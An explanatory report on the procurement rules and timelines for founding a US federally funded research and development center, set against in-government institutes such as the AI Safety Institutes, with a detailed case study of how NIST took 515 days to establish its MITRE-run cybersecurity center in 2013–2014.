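# How long it takes to establish a new federally funded research and development center, compared with an AI institute inside government

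## What a federally funded research center is, and how its founding can be timed

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a long-term research body that a US government agency pays for and a university, nonprofit or firm runs under contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory is one, and so is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a Congressional Research Service background report, traces the first of them to the Second World War. The government needed scientists for work on radar and the atomic bomb, and many people thought its rules were too inflexible for it to recruit and keep them.

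A government can also set up a new research body inside an existing department. Britain and the United States both chose this in the autumn of 2023, when each announced an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced AI models. Both institutes were in place within months. An agency that wants an FFRDC has to follow a procurement procedure first. How much longer that takes depends partly on the rules and partly on which start and end dates one uses.

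### Sponsor and operator

The sponsor of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is the agency that founds, funds and oversees it, and the operator is the organization that holds the contract to run it. Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. Several agencies may share a center if one of them agrees to act as primary sponsor. A written sponsoring agreement sets the center's mission and terms for at most five years at a time, and the sponsor may renew it after a review. Sponsors often renew these agreements. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

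Since 2025 the government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and agencies apply the new wording through temporary departures from the codified text. The *FAR Overhaul* keeps the same definition of a sponsor but slightly changes the description of an FFRDC. The older text expressed the government's intent that centers should not exploit their position to compete with companies, and the newer text forbids them from doing so.

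That position consists mostly of access beyond what an ordinary contract would allow. An FFRDC may see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary material, and may use government employees, equipment and property. Because this access could expose a company's trade secrets to a rival, the FAR attaches duties to it. The center must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, such as judging products that its parent organization sells. The ban on competing for federal contracts applies only to the center, so the rest of the parent organization may still bid. The center may also work for other agencies when the private sector does not offer the work.

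The other attraction is that a contractor employs the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. How much of this freedom centers have in practice is disputed. Gallo quotes a 2013 report in which three think tanks of differing politics complained that the Department of Energy made laboratory managers seek approval for decisions that should have been their own. Their complaint concerned large laboratories with on-site government overseers, and may apply less to a small center of analysts.

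### The centers that exist

In February 2026 there were 41 FFRDCs, and 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored them. The Department of Energy sponsored 16, the Department of Defense 10, the National Science Foundation (NSF) five, the Department of Homeland Security three, and the Department of Health and Human Services two. NASA, the Department of Transportation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, part of the Department of Commerce) sponsored one each. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the Social Security Administration co-sponsored the remaining one.

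The Department of Defense sorts these centers into three types, and NSF has adopted its classification. The spending figures in the table come from Gallo and cover federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024.

| Type | Number | Work | Example, operator and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | Develops and prototypes new technology | Los Alamos National Laboratory, Triad National Security, $3.9 billion |
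| Study and analysis center | 10 | Gives independent analysis and advice on policy and strategy | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, RAND, $78 million |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | Helps an agency choose, specify and test complex systems | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, MITRE, $24 million |

The time it takes to set up a center depends on its type, since a laboratory may need special buildings and equipment before it can start work, while a study center can begin with analysts and offices. It also depends on the operator. Three nonprofits run 13 of the 41 centers: MITRE has six, RAND four and the Institute for Defense Analyses three. When an agency picks one of them for a new FFRDC, the center starts as a unit of an organization that already has managers, researchers and experience with the rules.

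### Institutes inside government

An in-government institute is a unit that a department or agency creates within itself and that government staffs and directs. It needs no outside operator, so the government doesn't have to hold a competition to choose one. In the United States, the head of a department already has most of the powers needed to create such an institute.

The power to create the office comes largely from a short provision that lawyers call the housekeeping statute, which lets the head of a department make regulations for running the department and distributing its business. Department heads have combined it with their authority to delegate work to subordinates to set up offices that no act of Congress mentions. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes two instances in which this practice survived a challenge or review. In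 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare established an Office of Human Development Services, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, concluded that the two powers together permitted it. In *Willy v. Administrative Review Board*, a federal appeals court held that the Secretary of Labor had ample authority to create a board, appoint its members and let it make final decisions on his behalf. The court relied on a 1950 reorganization plan as well as the housekeeping statute.

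A new office can have staff on its first day by borrowing them from elsewhere in the department. Under section 3341 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the head of a department may lend employees from one bureau to another by written order for up to 120 days at a time, and may renew the loan, except for employees whom the law assigns exclusively to specific work. Loans that must be renewed every four months are, however, a weak basis for a lasting staff.

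Money is the tighter constraint, because a department can pay for the new unit from its existing budget only if the purpose fits what Congress provided the money for. If Congress has given funds to one named office for a particular task, the department generally cannot move them to another office without new legislation, and no official may spend more than Congress has appropriated. A department head also cannot override a structure that Congress has written into law. A department head acting alone can therefore open an institute quickly, but it will probably be small.

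If a department head can arrange something by order, that head or a successor can also change it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who has a specific statutory power to reorganize the department, moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one agency to another in 2003 and back again in 2005.

British ministers have similar discretion. On 22 July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Prime Minister created an AI Taskforce at the center of government and moved responsibility for the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott as the taskforce's head on 10 August, 19 days after the announcement.

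A British department that wants to create a body at arm's length from its ministers must submit a fully costed business case and win the approval of ministers in both the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*. The guidance allows such bodies only as a last resort, and officials must first consider alternatives, including doing the work in-house. This resembles the FAR's rule that an agency must first show that existing sources cannot do the work. In March 2026 the minister Anna Turley told Parliament that the British process had not changed since July 2024 (Turley (2026), in *Arms Length Bodies*). A unit inside a department avoids these requirements, which may explain why some functions stay there. The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) gave the Office for Local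 Government, then a unit of the housing department, as a possible example.

### Start, opening and first result

The two routes can be compared using three dates. The start date is the day a government first publicly announced that it would create the body. The opening date is the day the agency awarded the operating contract for an FFRDC, or the day the government declared an in-government institute established. The first-result date is the day the body first published an evaluation, guide or other product of its own work.

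Either kind of body may be doing little when it officially opens. An operator may sign a contract before it has hired a team, and a minister may declare an institute established when it has only a director and a few borrowed officials. The date of the first result is a partial check, but it makes a body that publishes a short guide early look quicker than one that spends a year on a difficult evaluation.

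In an invented example, officials begin privately drafting the case for a battery safety center on 1 September 2030. The head of the department announces the center in a speech on 1 March 2031, invites bids on 1 December 2031 and signs a contract with an operator on 1 June 2032. The center publishes its first guide on 1 December 2032. Under the definitions of start and opening dates above, founding the center took 15 months, from the speech to the contract. A department that wanted to look efficient could report six months by counting from the invitation to the contract, and a critic could report 27 months by counting from the first private draft to the first guide.

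If the department had kept the work in-house, and its head had announced the unit and declared it open in the same speech, the time from announcement to opening would have been zero, even though officials had been preparing for six months.

The public doesn't see this kind of preparation for either an FFRDC or a government institute. Agency staff may have spent months defining an FFRDC's mission, looking for alternatives and persuading their superiors before the agency announces it. Officials may also have found the budget, chosen the director and drafted the orders before a minister announces an institute. In Britain, a department must have its business case for an arm's-length body approved before it makes any announcement. Bidders prepare as well. The Department of Energy estimated in 2009 that a competition to run one of its existing laboratories took about 18 months of staff time, and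 that each bidder spent between $3 million and $5 million on its proposal.

The two routes may differ, however, in how much work happens before the public announcement. The FAR requires an agency to publish a notice before it signs the contract for a new FFRDC, so some of the work must take place in public. A minister setting up an internal unit can wait to announce it until nearly everything is ready. A comparison that begins at the public announcement will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference in effort, by an amount that can rarely be determined from public records.

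### The master list

The date a center first appears on the government's master list of FFRDCs is easy to find, but it can be later than the day the operator was free to start work. NSF keeps the list through its statistical arm, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), but does not decide which organizations qualify. According to the notes to the NCSES *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, NSF adds a center when the head of the sponsoring agency notifies it in writing that he or she has approved a new FFRDC. That letter can come some time after the contract, and the list is published annually.

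The NCSES list for 2026 also gives exact creation dates for four centers: 5 March 2009 for the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, 27 September 2012 for the health care center now called the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare, 19 September 2014 for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and 15 September 2016 for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. These dates help check when the contracts were awarded, though "created" might refer to either the award or the agency head's approval.

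Some new entries on the list of FFRDCs are organizations that already existed. The National Solar Observatory became a separate entry in October 2009, when it split from a larger astronomy center that was already an FFRDC. Green Bank Observatory left the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in October 2016 and rejoined it in October 2024. Both observatories already had their telescopes and staff when they were listed separately, so the dates of their entries are little help in estimating how long it takes to found a center from scratch.

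## What the procurement rules require before a new center can open

An agency must meet the ten conditions in FAR 35.017-2 before it establishes an FFRDC or changes the basic purpose and mission of an existing one. According to Gallo, the conditions come from a policy letter that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued in 1984, and the office wrote the letter's principles into the FAR in 1990.

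The FAR gives the conditions as a single list, lettered (a) to (j), but they belong to four different pieces of work.

| Stage | What the sponsor must ensure |
|---|---|
| Justification | Existing sources cannot effectively meet the need (a). The government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work (c). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy receives notice (d). The head of the agency approves (j). |
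| Public notice | The agency publishes its intention and invites comments (b). |
| Choice of operator | The operator is autonomous or a separate unit of a parent organization, works in the public interest, has no organizational conflicts of interest and discloses the center's affairs to the sponsor (h). |
| Sponsoring agreement | Controls keep costs reasonable (e). The mission is clear enough to separate the center's work from other contractors' work (f). Support stays reasonably steady (g). The center does no quantity production unless a law authorizes it (i). |

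Only the notice condition comes with a waiting period. An agency can meet the others as quickly as its staff can do the work.

### The sponsor's justification

The sponsor must establish that no existing source can effectively meet its special research need. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not specify a form or length for this finding, and no outside body has to agree with it.

Companies that sell technical services have an interest in disputing the need for a new center. The Professional Services Council, their trade association, has argued that private firms do systems engineering at least as well as FFRDCs, and that a 2009 reform of weapons purchasing had produced a sizable number of firms free of conflicts of interest. The Defense Business Board, a committee of business leaders that advises the Department of Defense, concluded in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of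 the technical services that once came only from FFRDCs. The board still saw good reasons to give some work to the centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information.

A sponsor planning a center of analysts or engineers will therefore find it easier to justify it by the need for independence and access than by the need for scarce skills. The argument from skills and equipment is stronger for a laboratory. Even the trade association accepts that FFRDCs maintain laboratories and test facilities that for-profit contractors don't have.

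Before an agency can found an FFRDC, it must have enough experts on its own staff to evaluate the center's work. This can be hard for some agencies, because an FFRDC can hire people whom the government cannot. Gallo cites a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, on how the Department of Homeland Security oversees its FFRDCs. GAO found that the responsible office was using incomplete survey responses from the centers' users without understanding the risks of doing so.

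The sponsor only has to notify the White House science office, which has no veto and no set period in which to respond. The head of the sponsoring agency approves the center, which for a center at NIST means the leadership of the Department of Commerce. Once the staff work is done, an agency head can give approval in a day because no other department has to agree, whereas two must agree to a British arm's-length body.

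### Public notice

There are two versions of the notice rule. The older one is in *5.205 Special situations* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The newer one is section 35.404 of the FAR overhaul text.

| | Codified text, 5.205(b) | Overhaul text, 35.404(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notices | At least three | At least one |
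| Where | The government's online contracting portal and the *Federal Register*, its daily official journal | The contracting portal |
| Timing | Over a 90-day period, before the agency establishes the center | 90 days or more before the agency issues the contract action |
| Content | The agency's intention, the scope and nature of the work, and a request for comments | The agency's intention and a request for comments |
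| Exception | No notice when a law requires the action | No notice when a law requires the action |

The overhaul reduces paperwork but saves hardly any time. An agency that spread its three notices across 90 days under the codified text could sign a contract about as soon as one that publishes a single notice and waits 90 days under the overhaul text. The new wording may be stricter in one respect, because it requires at least 90 days between the notice and the contract, while the codified text sets no express minimum after the last notice. On a lenient reading of the codified text, an agency could publish all three notices within a few weeks.

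Fewer people may learn of a plan under the newer rule, however, because contractors watch the portal, while university researchers and the public are more likely to see an announcement in the *Federal Register*. Both versions require the agency to request comments but not to answer them.

### Which version applies

The codified FAR, in its edition effective 13 March 2026, still contains the three-notice rule, but hardly any agency now follows it.

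In April 2025 President Trump ordered the FAR rewritten to keep only provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of the regulation, released new model text part by part between 2 May and 28 October 2025. It advised that agencies should generally adopt each part within 30 days by issuing a class deviation, a temporary departure from the codified text.

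The Department of Commerce adopted the new rules on competition, Part 6 of the FAR, in July 2025 through its *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). On 19 December 2025 its procurement chief signed a second *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), which covers Parts 1 through 53 and so includes the rules on FFRDCs. It stays in force until Commerce rescinds it or the FAR incorporates the new text. If NIST proposed another FFRDC today, Commerce would therefore have to publish one notice instead of three. Commerce's supplement to the FAR also has a section on establishing FFRDCs, 1335.017-2 (Lexaris, *48 CFR Part 1335*).

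The largest sponsors have made the same change. The Department of Energy (2025) adopted the new Part 35, which contains the FFRDC rules, and the Department of Transportation did so with immediate effect in *DOT RFO Deviation Part 35*. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, told its contracting officers in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* to apply the new text from 1 February 2026. Together with Commerce, these departments sponsor 28 of the 41 existing centers. Virtually all other agencies have adopted the model text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

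Agencies' own summaries can obscure the reduction from three notices to one. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35* (Koses, 2025) adopted the new text for the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, and described the FFRDC provisions as retained with plain-language improvements. This is accurate for nearly all of them. A marked-up comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring pairs each of the seven old subsections with a new one. The reduction is easy to miss because the old notice rule was in Part 5, on publicizing contracts, and the new one is in Part 35.

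As of autumn 2026, the rewritten Part 35 of the FAR was still a proposal. The White House budget office announced the first of three batches of proposed rules in June 2026 (OMB, 2026), and that batch included Parts 5 and 6 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). The FAR Council proposed the new Part 35 on 18 September and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule. On 1 October, Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that Kevin Rhodes, the official behind the overhaul, was staying on in a limited role to help complete it.

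Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* gives the end of 2026 as the goal for finishing the rulemaking. It also reports that the proposed rules go further than the model text, so the final notice rule could differ from the one Commerce now applies.

### Choosing the operator

Federal law normally requires an agency to award contracts through full and open competition, in which every qualified supplier may bid. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes an exception for "establishing or maintaining an essential engineering, research, or development capability" that an FFRDC provides (quoted in Gallo). An agency can therefore negotiate and sign a contract with a single organization if it justifies the decision in writing. The FAR overhaul cannot remove this exception because it is in a statute.

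Agencies nevertheless have good reasons to hold a competition. The operator they choose may run the center for decades, as has happened at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and once the center exists the sponsor can give it work without competition. The founding contract may be the only time rival organizations have to show what they would do and what they would charge. The Department of Defense also sponsors university affiliated research centers, which resemble FFRDCs but must belong to a university. It approves a new one only after a competitive selection, and then typically funds it without further competition.

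Gallo lists noncompetitive contracts to operate FFRDCs among the issues that interest Congress. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Department of Defense, found the lack of competition for much of the centers' work unjustified. An agency that picked an operator without inviting bids would be open to the same criticism, and organizations that had hoped to bid would have a reason to challenge the decision.

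A competition takes time, however, and an agency in a hurry might want to use the exemption. The Department of Energy's estimate of 18 months gives an idea of how much time this could save, though a small analysis center would presumably need a simpler competition than a large laboratory.

### The sponsoring agreement

The FAR leaves the form of the sponsoring agreement open, so the terms may be part of the operating contract or a separate document, as long as the sponsor clearly labels them as a sponsoring agreement. The overhaul text has five required subjects:

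- the purpose of the center;
- what happens if the relationship ends, including who owns buildings, equipment and other capital assets;
- how the parties will identify money that the center has earned and kept, and what they may do with it;
- the ban on competing for federal contracts, except for the contract to operate an FFRDC;
- whether the center may work for anyone other than its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure.

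A sponsor may also use the agreement to settle which costs need approval in advance and how to negotiate a fee.

An agency that already sponsors centers has an advantage at this stage, because the required provisions may appear in its general policies instead of in each agreement. The Department of Energy can reuse rules it has applied to 16 centers. A first-time sponsor has to write its own, and terms such as who owns the equipment can matter a great deal to an operator that plans to invest its own money.

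The mission statement is the hardest part to get right. Condition (f) requires it to be precise enough to distinguish the center's work from work that belongs to other contractors. Gallo notes that a poorly defined mission makes this distinction harder, and that critics accuse some FFRDCs of moving into fields that others already serve. But to change the center's basic purpose later, a sponsor must go through the ten conditions again, including public notice. Sponsors therefore have a reason to write a broad mission at the outset, and companies that fear losing work have a reason to object to it during the comment period.

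### Limits on defense money

Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the Defense Department from using its appropriations to establish new FFRDCs, for example in Section 8026 of Public Law 119-75. The ban must be renewed each year, but after more than three decades of renewals, Congress is unlikely to drop it.

Congress also caps the staff time that the department may buy from its existing FFRDCs. In 2018 department officials told GAO that demand for the centers' work was significantly greater than the cap allowed, so some projects had to wait for later years. Even without the ban, a new center would presumably have to take staff hours from the existing centers.

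The other restriction is in section 4126 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which the overhaul text repeats. It covers the Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Homeland Security, and the head of NASA. They may not spend money appropriated to the Department of Defense on operating an FFRDC that did not exist before 2 June 1986 until 60 days after Congress receives the agency head's report on the center's purpose, mission and general scope.

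The Secretary of Commerce is not on that list, and the annual ban applies to new Department of Defense centers. Neither restriction delays a center that Commerce founds with its own appropriation.

### The shortest lawful time

Notice is the only condition with a waiting period, so it sets the minimum time. For example, NIST might finish its justification in private, get the Secretary's approval and decide what the contract should contain, all before publishing its notice on Tuesday 2 February 2027. The earliest it could sign the contract would be Monday 3 May, 90 days later. If the notice was also the first public announcement, the time from start date to opening date would be 90 days.

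To meet that date, NIST would have to do everything else during the 90-day notice period. It could negotiate with a single operator under the competition exemption, or invite and judge bids. A competition has minimum periods for advertising and preparing proposals, but section 35.404 does not prevent an agency from running them during the notice period. An agency that did so would be choosing an operator before it had read all the comments on whether the center should exist.

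The calculation also depends on the meaning of "contract action," which the FFRDC rules do not define. The natural reading is the award of the contract. If a cautious agency lawyer took it to include the invitation to bid, the whole competition would have to come after the 90 days.

| Situation | Earliest contract after the first notice |
|---|---|
| Civilian agency, overhaul text | 90 days |
| Civilian agency, codified text | About 90 days, with three notices |
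| Center that a law requires | No waiting period |
| NASA or Homeland Security, with money appropriated to the Department of Defense | 90 days, if Congress receives the report by day 30 |
| Department of Defense | None while the annual ban is in force |

When Congress orders a center by law, as it did for homeland security in 2002, the agency can skip the notice, but it still has to find an operator and agree on terms. If such a center used defense money under section 4126, the minimum wait would be the 60 days after the report to Congress.

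A department head can announce an internal unit and open it on the same day, so the FFRDC rules alone add about three months. NIST's cybersecurity center took several times that long. NIST published notices in 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. Most of the time needed to establish an FFRDC must therefore go to work for which the FAR sets no time period.

### The stages with no fixed length

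The justification can take a few weeks or more than a year, depending on how many alternatives the agency examines and how much its leaders care about the project.

Next, the agency has to draft an invitation to bid that describes the work well enough for outsiders to propose how they would do it. This is difficult because nobody can fully specify several years of research in advance. Koses explains that, to give agencies more freedom, the overhaul dropped a section of Part 35 on how to write such descriptions. For complex projects, the contracting officer should still let potential bidders comment on the details, for example at a conference before proposals are due. Each round of comments adds time but may prevent a dispute later.

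Bidders then need time to prepare proposals, which must describe their technical and management approach, identify uncertainties, propose ways to resolve them, and name any scientific work they would subcontract. To limit the number of proposals, the new Part 35 directs contracting officers to send invitations first to technically qualified organizations, though they must also send them to others that appear qualified.

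Evaluation is slow for research contracts because price does not usually decide the winner. The agency's experts must compare the bidders' understanding of the work, ideas, staff, experience and access to laboratories, and judge how well each bidder would manage the center. The condition on government expertise also affects the schedule, because if only a few officials can judge the proposals, evaluation can go only as fast as they can work.

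In the last step, the parties negotiate the operating contract and the sponsoring agreement. Even if they already agree on the research, they still have to settle fees, who owns the equipment and whether the center may work for other agencies. An organization that runs several FFRDCs will have settled these questions before, often with the same agency.

A bid protest can add months at the end. A losing bidder, or a would-be bidder that the agency shut out, may ask GAO to review the decision, and GAO has 100 days to rule. While a timely protest is pending, the agency normally may not award the contract, or must stop work if it has already awarded it. If a bidder protested on day 90, just before the planned award, the contract could be delayed until day 190 even if the agency won. After a successful protest, the agency may have to evaluate the bids again. Bidders can also complain to the agency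 itself. The rules the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 include a 35-day target for deciding these complaints, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026).

The timing of a protest also affects how long it appears to take to found a center. A bidder's protest before the award pushes back the opening date, but one just after the award leaves that date unchanged and the center idle, so the delay shows up only in the date of the center's first result.

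## NIST's cybersecurity center, 2013 to 2014

NIST took 515 days, just under 17 months, to found the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE runs for it, from announcing the plan on 22 April 2013 to awarding the operating contract on 19 September 2014. NIST posted almost every step in the *Federal Register* or on the government's contracting portal, so the public record shows which steps took the most time and how much of the total the law required.

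The FFRDC supports the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a center inside NIST that federal staff manage. NIST created the center 14 months before it announced the FFRDC, which a contractor runs. The two are easy to confuse because the government's master list enters the FFRDC under the center's name.

### The host center

On 21 February 2012 NIST announced that it was establishing the host center with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, and officials signed a memorandum of understanding the same day. The center was to address security problems that many organizations share, such as protecting medical records, by using commercial products to build solutions that others could copy.

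NIST announced and opened the center at the same time, but the preparation came earlier. Congress had already given NIST $10 million for the center in its fiscal year 2012 budget, and NIST must have settled the terms with the state and county before the ceremony.

The center's first 11 company partners joined in April 2013, almost 14 months after it opened. In NIST's announcement, Maryland's governor welcomed them as its inaugural industry partners. Two months later there were 13, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, according to *NCCOE* (Dodson, 2013), a presentation by the head of the host center to NIST's outside advisers. The companies were to supply products and send engineers to work at the center with NIST's own.

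By then the center had three active projects. One concerned the exchange of patient records on mobile devices, and NIST had met possible suppliers for it on 17 April. The other two were for energy companies, and staff were still refining the designs. The center was also working on the second version of a method for checking where a cloud provider's servers are. It was doing all this in temporary space on a university campus at Shady Grove, Maryland, according to the *Minutes of the June 11-12, 2013, Meeting* of NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2013).

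So the host center was at work before NIST published its second notice about the FFRDC, and it continued while NIST prepared the contract. In February 2014 the state and county signed a new agreement with NIST to extend their cooperation, according to *Collaborating with State and Local Leaders on Cybersecurity* (2014) by Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director.

NIST wanted an FFRDC because it expected the center to outgrow its own staff. Dodson told the advisers that an FFRDC could expand and contract quickly in different fields and draw on the experts of a larger organization, and that its operator would have no profit motive to favor one product over another. Neutrality mattered more here than in most laboratories because the center's partners compete with each other and the operator might see their intellectual property.

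The plan was for eight laboratories that would host about 65 suppliers a year. Dodson put the average cost of operating one laboratory at $1.1 million a year and the FFRDC's overhead at $1.4 million. Eight laboratories plus overhead would therefore cost $10.2 million a year, close to the minimum of $10 million a year that NIST expected to spend. The state and county would contribute a building.

### The finding that no existing source would do

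In its first notice, *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013), NIST stated that no existing FFRDC or contract offered the range of services it wanted. It gave its evidence nearly nine months later, when it replied to public comments in a notice with the same title (2014).

NIST had reviewed the 40 FFRDCs that existed at the time and found one whose mission and vision statement included cybersecurity, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST described it as an Army-sponsored center. The institute's mission is to improve how organizations acquire, build and maintain software. NIST wanted a center that would work with companies to speed up the adoption of security products already on the market, and it judged the institute's mission and its staff's focus to be much narrower. NIST wrote that using the institute would significantly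 limit the services it could obtain and the projects it could take on.

A review of mission statements is a fairly weak test of what organizations can do. MITRE, which won the contract, already ran six FFRDCs and evidently had enough cybersecurity experts to satisfy NIST's evaluators, so at least one existing operator had the skills. But a center's mission limits the work it may accept, so the statements were relevant to whether NIST could lawfully and reliably send its work to an existing center.

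NIST could also have asked the Software Engineering Institute's sponsor to broaden that center's mission, but this would not have been much faster because the same ten conditions would have applied.

### The notices and the comments

The notices appeared on 22 April, 21 June and 16 July 2013. All three gave 22 July as the deadline for comments, 91 days after the first notice and six days after the last.

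Work on the proposal had begun earlier. NIST's docket number for the notices starts with 130212, which looks like a date, 12 February 2013. If it is, staff opened the file about ten weeks before the public heard of the plan.

The three texts were nearly identical. They all allowed other agencies to use the center and described the same work in the same order: technical research and engineering, project management, and running the building. In June NIST added a promise to summarize and answer all the comments publicly, which the notice rule did not require.

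Forty-six commenters responded. Three of them (7%) opposed the FFRDC, and two comments objected to government spending in general. The other 43 commenters (93%) sent 73 comments and questions, mostly about the procurement. Most commenters were apparently more interested in how to win the contract, or how it would work, than in whether the center should exist.

The opponents raised six objections.

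| Objection | Commenters | NIST's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of private firms could do the work. | 2 | Firms may have the skills, but the pursuit of profit and future business would make them less objective. |
| Firms can remove conflicts of interest, for example by selling parts of their business, and existing purchasing rules can prevent them. | 2 | The FFRDC rules keep conflicts from arising, and the operator may see the intellectual property of many competing companies. |
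| NIST had not clearly stated the center's basis, purpose and mission. | 2 | A draft of the request for proposals would be more specific. |
| NIST had not shown that existing contracts and FFRDCs were inadequate. | 1 | Its review of 40 centers had found none that was adequate. |
| A request for information or a draft request for proposals would bring many replies from qualified firms. | 1 | NIST would publish a draft. |
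| A new FFRDC would expose NIST to cost risks and to criticism from Congress. | 1 | Bidders would compete for the main contract, and NIST would negotiate the cost of each order under it. |

NIST conceded the point about skills, so its case rested on independence. It didn't explain why a firm couldn't resolve its conflict of interest by selling its product business, which would leave it with no product to favor. It argued instead that a structure that prevents conflicts is better than fixing them one by one. This is a fair argument for a center that depends on rival companies trusting it with their technology.

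The answer on cost is the weakest. NIST acknowledged that it could place later orders without further competition. Negotiating each order with a single supplier gives an agency some control over prices, but no competing offers to compare them with.

None of the objections changed the decision to found the center. The most visible change was that NIST added a step to the procedure it had announced in April, publishing a draft request for proposals.

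The project had few opponents, which is one reason to think that politics did not slow NIST down. Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland also championed it, taking credit for the host center's money and publicly supporting the FFRDC when NIST announced it. However, Dodson told the advisers in June 2013 that NIST was answering questions from the White House budget office and the Professional Services Council about the first notice.

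### Why the request for proposals was late

On 22 April 2013, NIST gave two different forecasts for issuing the request for proposals, the formal invitation to bid. It expected to issue the request in the summer, according to its *Federal Register* notice, or in the fall, according to its press release. In its July notice, published before the comment period closed, NIST still gave summer as the likely date. It issued the request on 2 April 2014, more than six months after the end of summer and more than three months after the end of fall.

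NIST gave no reason for the delay in its notices, so the causes have to be inferred from what it did in the meantime.

The additional draft explains part of it. On 26 December 2013 NIST announced that it had published parts of the request for proposals and invited comments until 17 January. It argued that this would help potential contractors understand the requirements better, which should make the later stages more efficient. On 8 January 2014 it held an industry day to explain the plan to possible bidders. The morning session, *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Proposed Federally Funded Research and Development*, was to cover the center and the draft. Companies could also market themselves to each other, which would help them form teams. Participants wrote their questions on index cards, and a panel answered as many as it could in the afternoon.

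Answering everything in writing lengthened the process. NIST published its reply to the 2013 comments on 10 January, the industry day questions and answers on 4 February (NIST, 2014), and its responses to comments on the draft on 19 February (NIST, 2014). The next day, it announced that it would issue the final request in about 16 days, or around 8 March (NIST, 2014). It issued the request 25 days later than that forecast.

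The final request came 97 days after the announcement of the draft. Before that, 157 days passed between the end of the comment period and the announcement of the draft. NIST had to go through the comments and write the request in that time. It seems to have written part of its reply to the comments then too, because it describes the draft as forthcoming in some passages and as already published in others.

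The federal government also shut down for 16 days in October 2013, an interruption serious enough that NIST's advisers gave it a section in their *2013 Annual Report* (2014). Even if all work on the FFRDC had stopped for those 16 days and taken another 16 to restart, the shutdown would account for about a fifth of the 157 days.

Inexperience is a more likely explanation for the rest, though the evidence is circumstantial. This was the first FFRDC for NIST and for the whole Department of Commerce, so staff had no earlier request for proposals or sponsoring agreement of their own to adapt. The team may also have been small, since the notices from April 2013 to the award list the same contract specialist, Keith Bubar, as the contact.

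NIST was also still deciding how large the contract should be. In December 2013 it proposed a maximum of $400 million for the first five years. In February it expected a maximum of $2 billion over 25 years, the same annual rate. By April the maximum had risen to $5 billion. An increase of that size must have required at least some new approvals or calculations, and it came while the request was overdue.

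### The competition and the award

NIST posted the final request on 2 April and opened it to all qualified bidders (NIST, 2014). It could have used the statutory exemption to negotiate with one organization, but it had told critics of the center's cost that it would hold as much competition as practicable.

Bidders originally had until 22 May. NIST amended the request four times by 13 May and extended the deadline to 29 May. On 9 May it showed bidders the center's temporary premises and a second building in Rockville, Maryland, that would become its permanent home. NIST told them that others would do the renovation, so they didn't have to include any building work in their offers.

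NIST received three offers, according to Federal Compass, a company that compiles federal contract data. It chose MITRE 113 days after the deadline.

The correct award date is Friday 19 September 2014, which appears in NIST's official notice (NIST, 2014), Federal Compass and the government's master list. Sources also give two later dates. Washington Technology's *MITRE to support NIST with cybersecurity FFRDC* gives Monday 22 September, the day NIST issued the notice, and misstates the contract's value as $5 million instead of $5 billion. The other date, 24 September, is when NIST put out its press release.

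### Where the 515 days went

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice and comments | 22 April to 22 July 2013 | 91 | 18% |
| Sorting comments and writing the partial draft | 22 July to 26 December 2013 | 157 | 30% |
| Consultation on the draft and final revisions | 26 December 2013 to 2 April 2014 | 97 | 19% |
| Bidders' preparation of proposals | 2 April to 29 May 2014 | 57 | 11% |
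| Evaluation, negotiation and award | 29 May to 19 September 2014 | 113 | 22% |

Nearly half the time, 254 days, went to the two middle stages, in which NIST turned its idea into a final request for proposals.

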